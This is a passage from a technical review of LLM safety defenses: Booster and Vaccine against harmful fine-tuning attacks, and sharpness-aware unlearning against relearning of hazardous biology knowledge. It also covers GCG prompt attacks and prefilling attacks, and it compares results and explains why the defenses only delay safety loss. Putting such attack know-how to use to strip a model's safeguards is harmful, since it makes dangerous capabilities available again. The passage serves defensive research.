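Huang and colleagues call the low starting point for fine-tuning strange, and conjecture that their penalty changes how learning to refuse affects the harmful loss. The form of the cross-entropy loss offers a more specific explanation. For a target token with probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is $p-1$, which is close to zero when the token is likely and close to $-1$ when it is unlikely. Making harmful answers less likely therefore tends to steepen the harmful loss, which a penalty on its slope discourages. The slope with respect to the weights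 also depends on other things, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

A model can refuse reliably with a harmful loss of 1.74. This loss is normally averaged over the tokens of a harmful answer, with each token predicted from the answer so far. To refuse, the model only has to make the opening words unlikely, and it may still continue the answer fluently if someone supplies them.

Booster slows the fall in harmful loss during an attack. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the ordinarily aligned model's harmful loss started high and dropped sharply. Booster's started lower but fell slowly, and after 2,000 steps it was higher than the other model's. Booster's harmful score also stayed much lower throughout.

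### Results by harmful share and sample count

The main experiments align Llama2-7B with 5,000 safe demonstrations and 5,000 harmful answers, then fine-tune it on 1,000 customer examples from SST2. RepNoise, one of the baselines, also uses harmful answers in alignment, but trains the model's internal activations on them to resemble random noise. The harmful scores are as follows:

| Harmful share | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
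|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| Average | 33.6 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 10.9 |

All four models were about equally safe after training on clean data, so Booster's advantage doesn't come from starting out safer. Booster also had higher task accuracy, averaging 93.0% against 90.4% for ordinary alignment. Most of that difference comes from the clean dataset, where the ordinarily aligned model reached only 81.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary alignment had overfitted and taught the model to refuse harmless requests too.

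The protection weakens as the customer's dataset grows. With the harmful share held at 10%, Booster scored 3.8 after training on 500 samples, 20.1 after 1,500, 33.6 after 2,000 and 50.9 after 2,500. Ordinary alignment rose only from 74.0 to 75.3 between 2,000 and 2,500 samples. Booster's score was still rising quickly, so its 24-point lead would probably have shrunk further with more data, and the defense seems to delay the loss of safety rather than prevent it.

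These runs also suggest that training length matters separately from the number of harmful examples. Booster scored 25.5 on a dataset of 1,000 samples with a 20% harmful share and 33.6 on one of 2,000 samples with a 10% share. Both datasets contain 200 harmful examples, but the second takes twice as many training steps.

### Results by task and model

The next table gives harmful scores at a 10% harmful share. AG News is a task of sorting news articles into four topics.

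| Model and customer task | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| Llama2-7B, AG News | 30.7 | 25.2 | 7.1 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 23.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 43.4 | 36.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 64.3 | 45.0 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 25.5 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 37.9 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

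The Llama2-7B figures for GSM8K come from the paper's more detailed runs on that task. The paper's main comparison of tasks lists 14.8 for ordinary alignment and 6.4 for Booster, but 14.8 exactly matches the detailed result with 5% harmful data, so the main comparison probably used less harmful data than stated.

Booster cut the harmful score by only 4 points on AlpacaEval. This is a worrying exception, because many customers would train on data closer to open-ended instructions than to film-review labels. But the weak result may be due to longer training rather than the type of data. The AlpacaEval runs made 100 passes over 700 examples, or 7,000 steps, whereas the other tasks took 2,000. Booster also did badly in the longest SST2 run, which took 5,000 steps. Running AlpacaEval for 2,000 steps would help separate the two explanations.

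The results on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B are more encouraging. These 2024 models are now old, but they were considerably better than Llama2-7B, and Booster protected them at least as well in relative terms.

### How much harmful data it needs

Booster works with surprisingly few harmful answers, but fails abruptly below a certain number:

| Harmful answers used in alignment | Harmful score after the attack |
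|---|---|
| 5 | 65.9 |
| 10 | 61.0 |
| 20 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 |

The differences among the last four rows are probably noise. The final row appears to use the default configuration, which scored 8.3 in the main results.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to having too few examples to approximate a harmful perturbation. That would explain why Booster didn't help, but with 20 or fewer examples it did worse than ordinary alignment, which scored 33.7 under the same attack. One possible reason is that the penalty on the slope vanishes wherever the harmful gradient is zero, including at weights where the model has memorized the harmful answers. Memorizing 20 answers is far easier than memorizing 5,000. Measuring the harmful loss on the small sets at the end of alignment would test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

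Fifty examples may be enough because the defender's and the attacker's harmful answers both come from BeaverTails. If those answers have a similar style, their gradients probably share a large component. A small sample would capture that component, but gradients from other harmful data might lack it.

The datasets may also overlap. Huang and colleagues state that the defender's harmful examples differ from the attacker's, but in *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues report overlaps between the alignment, attack and test portions of the data that Booster used. They built separate portions, still from BeaverTails, and reran the comparison on Llama2-7B with a 20% harmful share. Averaged over three runs, Booster still reduced the harmful score from 36.3 to 14.3 on SST2, from 34.6 to 15.9 on AG News and from 23.9 to 9.1 on GSM8K, so overlap can't explain most of its benefit. On AlpacaEval, which they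 ran once, it again helped very little, reducing the score from 39.5 to 36.9. Vaccine did worse than ordinary alignment on three of the four tasks, and scored 44.2 on SST2.

### Cost and tuning

The three gradients make alignment take more than three times as long. Aligning Llama2-7B took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary alignment and 1.06 for Vaccine, and peak memory rose from 49.3 GB to 57.9 GB. Customer fine-tuning needs no extra compute. Booster did little damage to the model's other abilities. Before any customer fine-tuning, Gemma2-9B answered 13.4% of GSM8K problems correctly after Booster, 13.8% after ordinary alignment and 9.5% after Vaccine.

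Choosing the settings is harder because the results are sensitive to both $\lambda$ and the step length $\alpha$. The harmful score was 5.2 with $\lambda$ at 20, but 23.4 at 50 and 77.2 at 100, far worse than with no defense. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary with the customer's task, which the provider doesn't know when it aligns the model. They used one set of values for all four tasks.

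Nguyen and colleagues found that even a well-tuned model remains vulnerable to training with more passes and a higher learning rate. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Booster's first author co-wrote, likewise describes defenses that "vaccinate" a model in advance as fragile, because the model can still learn harmful knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps.

### Combining Booster with Vaccine

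A provider can combine Vaccine and Booster by replacing $f(w)$ in Booster's objective with Vaccine's worst-case alignment loss. Each step then needs four forward-backward passes.

Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine combined with Booster, using 500 safe demonstrations instead of 5,000. Averaged over customer datasets of 500 to 2,500 samples, the harmful score was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the two together. The benefit was clearest with 500 customer samples, where adding Vaccine to Booster lowered the score from 12.2 to 6.0. However, the combination did not make up for having fewer demonstrations. With 2,500 customer samples, it still scored 68.7. With 1,000, Booster alone scored 26.6, compared with 8.3 when it had all 5,000 demonstrations.

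Akram and colleagues got a less favourable result when they combined Booster with Vaccine and attacked Llama-2-7B with 500 harmful examples. The combined model produced the least harmful text according to OpenAI's moderation tool, scoring 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. But it refused only 20% of the harmful prompts, while Booster alone refused 50%. They interpret this as a possible trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals, but the test was too small to establish one.

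Their settings are another reason for doubt. They set $\lambda$ to 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than Booster's default. In the original experiments, even a $\lambda$ of 0.1 left the harmful score at 25.6, so at 0.001 Booster's penalty may have had almost no effect. They also didn't test an ordinarily aligned model, which would have shown whether the penalty had an effect.

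## Sharpness-aware unlearning and relearning attacks

Unlearning can also include a simulated attack step during training. Fan and colleagues treat a relearning attack as a small adversarial change to the weights, and train the model so that the unlearned knowledge stays forgotten after the worst such change. SAM approximately solves this kind of problem, so they apply it to the forget loss and leave the rest of the unlearning objective unchanged.

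### Negative preference optimization

Their main base method is negative preference optimization (NPO). It adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every text in the forget set as rejected. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

$$\ell_f(w)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)\right]$$

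where $D_f$ is the forget set, $\pi_w(x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to text $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ is the original model's probability for it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. With $r=\pi_w(x)/\pi_0(x)$, the loss on one text is $\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, which falls towards zero as the text becomes less probable. Its gradient is

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log\pi_w(x)$$

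The fraction starts at 1 and shrinks as unlearning proceeds. Suppose a 500-token passage has become $e^{100}$ times less probable, an average drop of only 0.2 in each token's log-probability. The fraction is then 0.54 if $\beta$ is 0.01 and 0.013 if $\beta$ is 0.05, the two ends of the range that Fan and colleagues searched. NPO therefore gives less weight to passages that unlearning has already made much less probable. Maximizing the prediction loss directly doesn't reduce their weight in this way and can severely damage the model.

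The retain term is the ordinary prediction loss on unrelated text from Wikipedia.

### Relearning as an adversary in weight space

Fine-tuning on forget-set text raises the forget loss. Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker maximizes exactly this loss within a radius $\rho$, which turns unlearning into

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(w+e)+\lambda\,\ell_r(w)$$

The perturbation affects only the forget loss. The developer needs the retained abilities to survive unlearning, but has no reason to protect them from an attacker.

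SAM's approximate solution is $\hat e=\rho\,\nabla\ell_f/\|\nabla\ell_f\|$. For a single text, NPO's gradient is a positive multiple of $\nabla\log\pi_w(x)$, so $\hat e$ points straight down the prediction loss. It is therefore one relearning step on that text, rescaled to length $\rho$. (In a larger batch, NPO weights the texts unequally, so the directions differ somewhat.) The update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\left(\nabla\ell_f(w+\hat e)+\lambda\nabla\ell_r(w)\right)$$

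Each update of NPO with SAM takes three gradients, two on forget-set text and one on retained text, while plain NPO takes two. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) measured 11.1 seconds per step with SAM and 6.5 without. TAR also simulates attacks during training but needs far more compute. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that NPO with SAM matches TAR's robustness.

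This training is meant to find a region where the forget loss is low and flat, so the prediction loss on forget-set text should stay *high* throughout it. Huang and colleagues saw the harmful loss explode when they rewarded a high loss after a simulated attack. SAM is probably less likely to cause this with NPO, because NPO's forget loss can't fall below zero and the reward for raising the prediction loss fades as that loss grows.

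### From slope to curvature

To first order, SAM minimizes $\ell_f+\rho\|g\|$, where $g=\nabla\ell_f$. The link to curvature comes from differentiating the slope. With $H$ for the Hessian of the forget loss and $v=g/\|g\|$,

$$\nabla\|g\|=\nabla(g^\top g)^{1/2}=\tfrac{1}{2}(g^\top g)^{-1/2}\cdot 2Hg=Hv$$

The product $Hv$ gives the change in the gradient per unit of movement along $v$. Two gradients a short distance $\mu$ apart are enough to estimate it:

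$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\ell_f(w+\mu v)-\nabla\ell_f(w)}{\mu}$$

Fan and colleagues conclude that training drives $\|Hv\|$ towards zero as it converges, but this doesn't follow. Without the retain term, a stationary point satisfies $g+\rho Hv=0$, so $\|Hv\|=\|g\|/\rho$. With their radius of $\rho=0.01$, the curvature vector $Hv$ at such a point is 100 times as long as the gradient $g$. If the gradient is exactly zero, $v$ is undefined. SAM does penalize this curvature, but how much remains has to be measured.

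### Four other ways to smooth the forget loss

If flatness is what protects the model, other ways of producing it should work too. Fan and colleagues tried four. Randomized smoothing replaces the worst displacement with Gaussian noise and minimizes the average loss:

$$\ell_f^{RS}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\ell_f(w+\delta)\right]$$

They estimated this average from three noise samples. The gradient penalty puts the slope into the objective explicitly:

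$$\ell_f^{GP}(w)=\ell_f(w)+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f(w)\|$$

Curvature regularization penalizes the change in the gradient over a short step along it, with strength $\gamma$:

$$\ell_f^{CR}(w)=\ell_f(w)+\gamma\left\|\nabla\ell_f(w+\mu v)-\nabla\ell_f(w)\right\|$$

Weight averaging leaves the loss alone and keeps a running mean of the weights, where $n$ counts the checkpoints already in the mean:

$$\bar w\leftarrow\frac{n\bar w+w_t}{n+1}$$

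Unlearning lasted 125 steps. Weight averaging began at step 100 and added a checkpoint every five steps, so the average covers only the end of training. The paper defines the average over checkpoints from SAM-based unlearning but lists the method in its results as NPO with weight averaging, so those results may include some of SAM's benefit.

### Results on hazardous biology

The test model was Zephyr-7B-beta, which is now long outdated. The table gives unlearning effectiveness on the WMDP biology questions, with a ceiling of about 0.75, the score for random guessing. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, measures the abilities left after unlearning. The relearning columns give the number of forget-set samples used for relearning, in one pass unless stated otherwise.

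| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Curvature regularization | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
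| Weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

SAM helps most against the smallest attack. With 20 samples, unlearning effectiveness fell by 0.04 with SAM, compared with 0.17 for plain NPO. With 60 samples, it fell by 0.29, which is still about four fifths of the 0.37 drop for plain NPO, and the model trained with SAM answered 55% of the questions correctly.

Three passes over 20 samples expose the model to as much text as one pass over 60. The two attacks were equally damaging for plain NPO, but for NPO with SAM the repeated samples did much less harm (0.59 against 0.45). SAM seems to protect better against repeated samples than against new ones, which an attacker can usually find.

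General ability declined slightly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 0.44 to 0.42. NPO itself probably caused a much larger decline, since RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP paper, left the same model at 0.57.

The gradient penalty did much worse than SAM, which is odd because SAM at a radius of 0.01 is, to first order, a gradient penalty with a weight of 0.01. But Fan and colleagues searched weights from 1 to 10 for the penalty, which are at least 100 times larger. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether SAM's perturbed gradient adds anything that a well-chosen gradient penalty lacks.

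Later papers have extended two of the alternatives. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) averages several separate NPO solutions. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, averaging made the unlearned knowledge markedly harder to recover by fine-tuning on generic Wikipedia text, which the paper attributes to a smoother loss landscape. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) argues that simpler optimizers, including zeroth-order methods, make unlearning more robust. Zeroth-order methods estimate gradients using only loss values at slightly shifted weights, which smooths the loss in much the same way as randomized smoothing.

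SAM no longer has the best result on this test. In their work on model immunization, Nguyen and colleagues added terms to NPO for plateaus and for the condition number (the ratio of largest to smallest curvature). After relearning on 60 samples, effectiveness was 0.64. Their plain NPO model fell to 0.37, the same as in the earlier experiment, so comparing 0.64 with SAM's 0.45 is probably fair.

### Other unlearning methods and other relearning data

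Fan and colleagues also added SAM to two other unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the prediction loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. After three passes of relearning over 20 samples, its effectiveness was 0.36 without SAM and 0.53 with it. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, and SAM raised its effectiveness only from 0.36 to 0.41.

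They attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it changes only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while an attacker can change all of them. In support, they found that perturbing layers 1 to 7 gave more protection than perturbing layers 5 to 7. It would be useful to know what happens when the perturbation covers all 32 layers.

The gains were smaller on MUSE, which tests memory of specific texts. The table gives overlap scores on the forget set, where lower is better.

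| Forget set and measure | Original model | NPO after relearning | NPO with SAM after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim | 58.3 | 56.6 | 51.5 |
| News, knowledge | 62.9 | 57.6 | 54.7 |
| Books, verbatim | 99.6 | 67.5 | 58.4 |
| Books, knowledge | 58.3 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

Before the attack, both methods had cut verbatim recall to zero on both sets. On the news articles, relearning restored most of it whether or not the developer had used SAM.

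A relearning test can overstate how much knowledge was left in the weights, because fine-tuning may teach the model something new. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this problem, and also finds that relearning tends to need fewer samples when its data has the same format as the unlearning data. Fan and colleagues drew their relearning and unlearning data from the same collection of biology texts. They also ran attacks using 60 samples from AG News, GSM8K or SST2, which mostly avoid the problem because none of those datasets is about hazardous biology. Any biology that comes back must have been in the model already. NPO with SAM stayed more effective than plain NPO on all three. That result also matters for accidental relearning, where a developer fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose.

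### Adversarial prompts

An attacker can try to recover unlearned knowledge by changing the prompt instead of the weights. Fan and colleagues tested this with an enhanced version of GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to the prompt. Plain NPO lost much of its effectiveness under this attack, while NPO with either SAM or randomized smoothing lost none.

To explain this, Fan and colleagues compared the unlearned and original models token by token, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With plain NPO, the divergence was very small over the first few tokens of an answer, and the models differed only later. With smoothing, the first tokens differed too. They link plain NPO's weakness to a similar weakness in safety training, which often changes only the opening of an answer.

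The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation in a few models, and it doesn't show why perturbing the weights should change the first tokens in particular. The benefit didn't reappear when Yan and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned the WMDP biology material. In multi-turn conversations designed to draw out forbidden content, attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time with SAM, 21.9% with plain NPO and 24.2% on the original model. When the attacker supplied the first 15 tokens of the answer, the rates were 32.5%, 31.9% and 38.2%. If SAM's benefit lies in the opening tokens, it should help little in that last test, because the attacker has already written them. The multi-turn result is harder to explain if SAM is a general defense against prompting.

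### What the loss plots show

The most direct evidence for flatness is a set of pictures. Fan and colleagues plot

$$f(x,y)=L(w+x\,r_1+y\,r_2)$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss on the forget set and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random Gaussian directions. Around the plain NPO model, at the centre of the plot, the loss changes abruptly. Around all five smoothed models, it changes much less. The same plots on the retain set look nearly alike for every method, so smoothing has mainly affected the forget data.

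These plots are reasonable evidence about *average* sharpness. A random direction mixes all the model's curvatures, so a visible change along it suggests that the loss is sharp in many directions or extremely sharp in a few. But the plots provide little evidence about the direction a relearning attack takes, and they don't include a number to compare with resistance to relearning.

SAM trains the model to keep a low forget loss even after a damaging displacement, which may simply raise the prediction loss on the forget-set text at the starting point. The attacker would then need longer to bring it down, whether or not the surrounding loss landscape was flat. Neither the plots nor the effectiveness scores rule out this alternative explanation. Two models can both answer at chance and still give very different probabilities to the forget-set text. One could test the explanation by running plain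 NPO until its prediction loss matched that of the SAM model and then attacking both, but Fan and colleagues report no such comparison.

Work on image classifiers also suggests that unlearning doesn't always move a model into a sharper minimum. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) measured flatness as the share of perturbed losses that stay close to the original loss. It found that models trained without SAM could become flatter after unlearning, and suggests that unlearning had undone some of their overfitting. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared SAM-trained classifiers with "grokked" ones, which began to generalize only after training long past the point where they had memorized their data. After unlearning 30% of the training images by gradient ascent, the grokked model still classified 1.7% of those images correctly, compared with 9.1% for the SAM-trained model.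 The paper concludes that flatness alone can't explain the grokked model's advantage, though this experiment tested how well the models unlearned, not how well they resisted relearning.

### Replications and a rival explanation

Independent tests have been less favourable to SAM. Yan and colleagues reran it on the Harry Potter books from MUSE and also tested their own method, PRISM, which adds two components to SAM. PRISM trains a small classifier to detect forget-set content from the model's activations, then shifts the activations during unlearning until the classifier no longer detects it. It also removes the part of the forget gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient.

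| Method | Forget verbatim, 50 attack steps | Retain knowledge, 50 attack steps | Forget verbatim, 100 attack steps | Forget knowledge, 100 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 3.2 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 34.1 |
| NPO with retain term | 3.5 | 25.0 | 17.6 | 33.8 |
| NPO with SAM | 3.5 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| PRISM | 0.7 | 46.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 |

After 100 steps, SAM had reduced verbatim recall by 5 points relative to plain NPO but hadn't reduced recovered knowledge. The result after 50 steps is more worrying because the model's knowledge of the *retain* set had fallen from 32.8 before the attack to 8.7, so its low scores on the forget set partly reflect general damage to the model. With longer unlearning, the SAM model's retained knowledge dropped to nearly zero even without an attack.

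PRISM's results suggest that weight-space smoothing helps somewhat. Removing it raised verbatim recall after 100 steps from 6.8 to 16.7, though recovered knowledge stayed about the same. Flattening appears to hinder recovery of a text's exact wording more than recovery of its facts, and the facts are what matter for dangerous knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues tested SAM on Llama-3.1-8B with a stricter attack. They unlearned a full set of facts, fine-tuned on 80% of them, and measured recovery on the other 20%, so the attack couldn't directly teach the tested answers. SAM sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) separately tested unlearning methods, including NPO with SAM, across a range of learning rates and found that none could prevent relearning.

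Xiao and colleagues explain relearning by the directions in which unlearning moves the model's activations. They find the principal components of the activations on the forget set, the directions along which those activations vary most. A few dominant components carry most of the variance. Unlearning mostly shifts these, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the shift. In a linearized model, the share of the change that an attack reverses along component $k$ after $T$ steps is about

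$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. By the time an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore removed the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, which forced unlearning into the minor ones. They added this step to a method that already filtered dominant directions out of the gradient. Under attack, accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions rose by 5.7 points, from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy rose by 17.7 points, so the choice of directions matters.

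This account is similar to the flatness account because its formula describes gradient descent in a quadratic valley, with variance playing the role of curvature. An attack therefore works fastest where the curvature is highest. SAM defends the changes in these steep directions, where the attacker is strongest, while Xiao and colleagues move the changes to directions where the attacker is slow. Moving them works better on the evidence so far.

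### Erasing hallucinations in multimodal models

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, January 2026) applies sharpness-aware unlearning to models that take images as well as text. It aims to reduce object hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the picture. Its method, SARE, builds on EFUF, an earlier unlearning method that lowers the probability of phrases naming absent objects and trains on accurate phrases and whole sentences to preserve everything else. SARE applies SAM only to the loss that lowers the probability of those phrases, just as Fan and colleagues apply it only to the forget loss.

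The main measure is the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image. The relearning attack fine-tunes the model on 140 of the original hallucinated samples.

| Model and method | Untreated | After unlearning | After relearning | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
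| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

SARE starts from a lower hallucination rate, so the increases after relearning are the fairer comparison. On LLaVA, relearning added 0.2 points for SARE and 7.1 for EFUF. On mPLUG-Owl, it added 8.5 and 15.5 points, so SARE roughly halved the increase. These relative gains are larger than those SAM produced on hazardous knowledge under the bigger attacks, perhaps because a tendency to name absent objects is easier to suppress permanently than a body of facts. SARE's benefit depends on the radius. At 0.15 instead of the default 0.05, SARE left LLaVA hallucinating as often as the untreated model.

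Each step of SARE takes just 1.07 times as long as a step of EFUF, because SARE trains only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model and reuses the encoder's output for the second gradient.

Fang and colleagues credit SARE's robustness to a flatter loss, but they never measured flatness. They explain in a footnote that calculating exact sharpness required too much computation, so they used the damage from relearning and fine-tuning as a proxy. This makes the argument circular, because the same results are both the evidence of flatness and what flatness is supposed to explain.

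## How well one small step stands in for a long attack

Vaccine, Booster and sharpness-aware unlearning each prepare a model for fine-tuning by simulating a single step of fixed length. A real attack takes many steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. Huang and colleagues test Booster against about 2,000 steps of AdamW. Fan and colleagues' relearning attacks on hazardous biology take at most 60 steps, so the gap between simulation and attack is smaller there.

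The simulated step can approximate an attack poorly for four reasons: the attack goes further, its direction changes along the way, its optimizer rescales the gradient, and the defender's training leaves out second-order terms.

### Distance

Neither paper reports how far its attacks move the weights, but the learning rate gives a rough idea. Adam's first step changes nearly every weight by the learning rate, however small that weight's gradient is. If an attacker trains all 7 billion weights of a model at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the first step has length

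$$10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^{9}}\approx 0.84$$

Fan and colleagues use a radius of 0.01 for SAM, so this one step would go 84 times as far as the perturbation in training.

LoRA attacks move less because they train fewer parameters. Suppose the attacker trains 64 rank-32 adapters for matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million parameters. At the learning rate in Booster's tests, also $10^{-5}$, a full-sized Adam step has length 0.04. Booster's simulated step of 0.1 would be as long as two or three of these. Over 2,000 steps, the attacker could travel about 82 in a straight line, or about 1.8 if the steps pointed in unrelated directions.

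These estimates measure only distance, and much of the movement may hardly affect safety. But they suggest that when these defenses work, they work far beyond the radius used in training.

### Changes of direction and adaptive optimizers

Suppose an attacker minimizes a harmful loss with two weights, $h=\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$, starting at $x=1$, $y=10$. Each weight contributes half of the initial loss of 100. The gradient is $(100,10)$, so a normalized step goes almost entirely along $x$. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 brings $x$ to zero and $y$ to 9.9. The loss is now about 49, and the next step points along $y$, nearly at right angles to the first. A defender who simulated only the first step would have trained against the attacker reducing the loss from $x$, but not the equal loss from $y$.

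Adam's first step would instead change $x$ and $y$ by the same amount, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's own recent size. Booster and SAM divide the whole gradient by its total length, which doesn't change its direction. Their normalization is still like Adam's in one way, since flattening the loss doesn't shorten the simulated step and does little to shorten Adam's.

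### Second-order terms

SAM and Booster both take the shortcut of treating the simulated displacement as a constant. For one short step the error is usually small, but it grows with the number of steps. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a small change to the starting weights along a direction of constant curvature $c$ shrinks after $K$ attack steps by a factor of

$$(1-\eta c)^K$$

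The shortcut sets this factor to 1. With $\eta c=0.01$, the true value is 0.99 after one step and 0.53 after 64. A longer simulation therefore predicts more accurately where the attack goes, but gives a worse estimate of how to change the starting weights in response.

### How much time flatness buys

A simple example shows what to expect from a flatter loss. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any of the papers. Let the safety loss at distance $d$ from the aligned weights be

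$$\frac{c}{2}\,d^2$$

and suppose the safeguard fails when this loss reaches 1. Each attack step moves the weights another 0.01 along a straight line. Failure comes at a distance of $\sqrt{2/c}$, which takes $100\sqrt{2/c}$ steps.

The safeguard fails after about 14 steps when the curvature $c$ is 100, and after about 45 when $c$ is 10. Making the loss ten times flatter therefore makes the safeguard last only 3.2 times as many steps, and the attacker can cancel that gain by raising the learning rate by a factor of 3.2. To last 2,000 steps, the model would need a curvature of 0.005, which is 20,000 times flatter than $c=100$.

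The defender does worst when the attack moves in a straight line. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance from the start would grow with the square root of their number, and the safeguard would last about 200 steps with $c=100$ and 2,000 with $c=10$. Flattening that cut $c$ tenfold would then make the safeguard last ten times as long, but it would still only delay the attack.

In the experiments, too, these methods seem to delay the damage. On SST2, Booster's harmful score after 2,000 customer examples matched that of ordinary alignment after 1,000, so the same damage took twice as much data and twice as many steps. The delay was shorter by the end on GSM8K, where Booster's harmful score was 38.5 with 2,000 examples and ordinary alignment's was 41.6 with 1,500. For unlearning, NPO with SAM had an effectiveness of 0.45 after relearning on 60 samples. Plain NPO would fall to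 that level after roughly 33 samples, if its effectiveness falls steadily between the measurements at 20 and 40.

### What happens when the radius changes

Huang and colleagues varied the length $\alpha$ of Booster's simulated step and kept everything else fixed:

| Step length $\alpha$ | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary alignment) | 31.8 | 93.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 92.8 |
| 0.1 (default) | 8.3 | 93.2 |
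| 0.5 | 72.4 | 92.7 |
| 1 | 78.0 | 89.1 |

The gap between 4.7 and 8.3 may well be chance, since what looks like the default configuration scored 4.0 in another of the paper's experiments. A step ten times shorter worked about as well, which is odd if the step protects the model by resembling a long attack. It makes more sense if Booster works mainly by reducing the slope of the harmful loss at the starting point, because a very short step can still measure that slope well.

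At step lengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, the model ended up far more harmful than with no defense. A longer step also strengthens Booster's penalty, which to first order is $\lambda\alpha$ times the slope, but this can't fully explain the failure. The harmful score was 78.0 with $\lambda=5$ and $\alpha=1$, but 23.4 with $\lambda=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$, which gives the same product.

Huang and colleagues suggest that long steps make training unstable and no longer simulate a harmful perturbation. The Taylor expansion of Booster's penalty points to a more specific problem. Curvature lowers the penalty, and its weight relative to the slope is $\alpha/2$. One extra unit of curvature therefore offsets only 0.005 units of slope at $\alpha=0.01$, but half a unit at $\alpha=1$. With long steps, training could reduce the penalty by making the harmful loss rise again some distance away while leaving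 it steep nearby, so an attacker taking small steps would still make quick progress. This is a guess, because the expansion is unreliable for long steps and the paper doesn't measure curvature.

For SAM, Fan and colleagues tried three radii on the Harry Potter books:

| Radius $\rho$ | Retain knowledge after unlearning | Forget verbatim after relearning | Forget knowledge after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
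| No SAM | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

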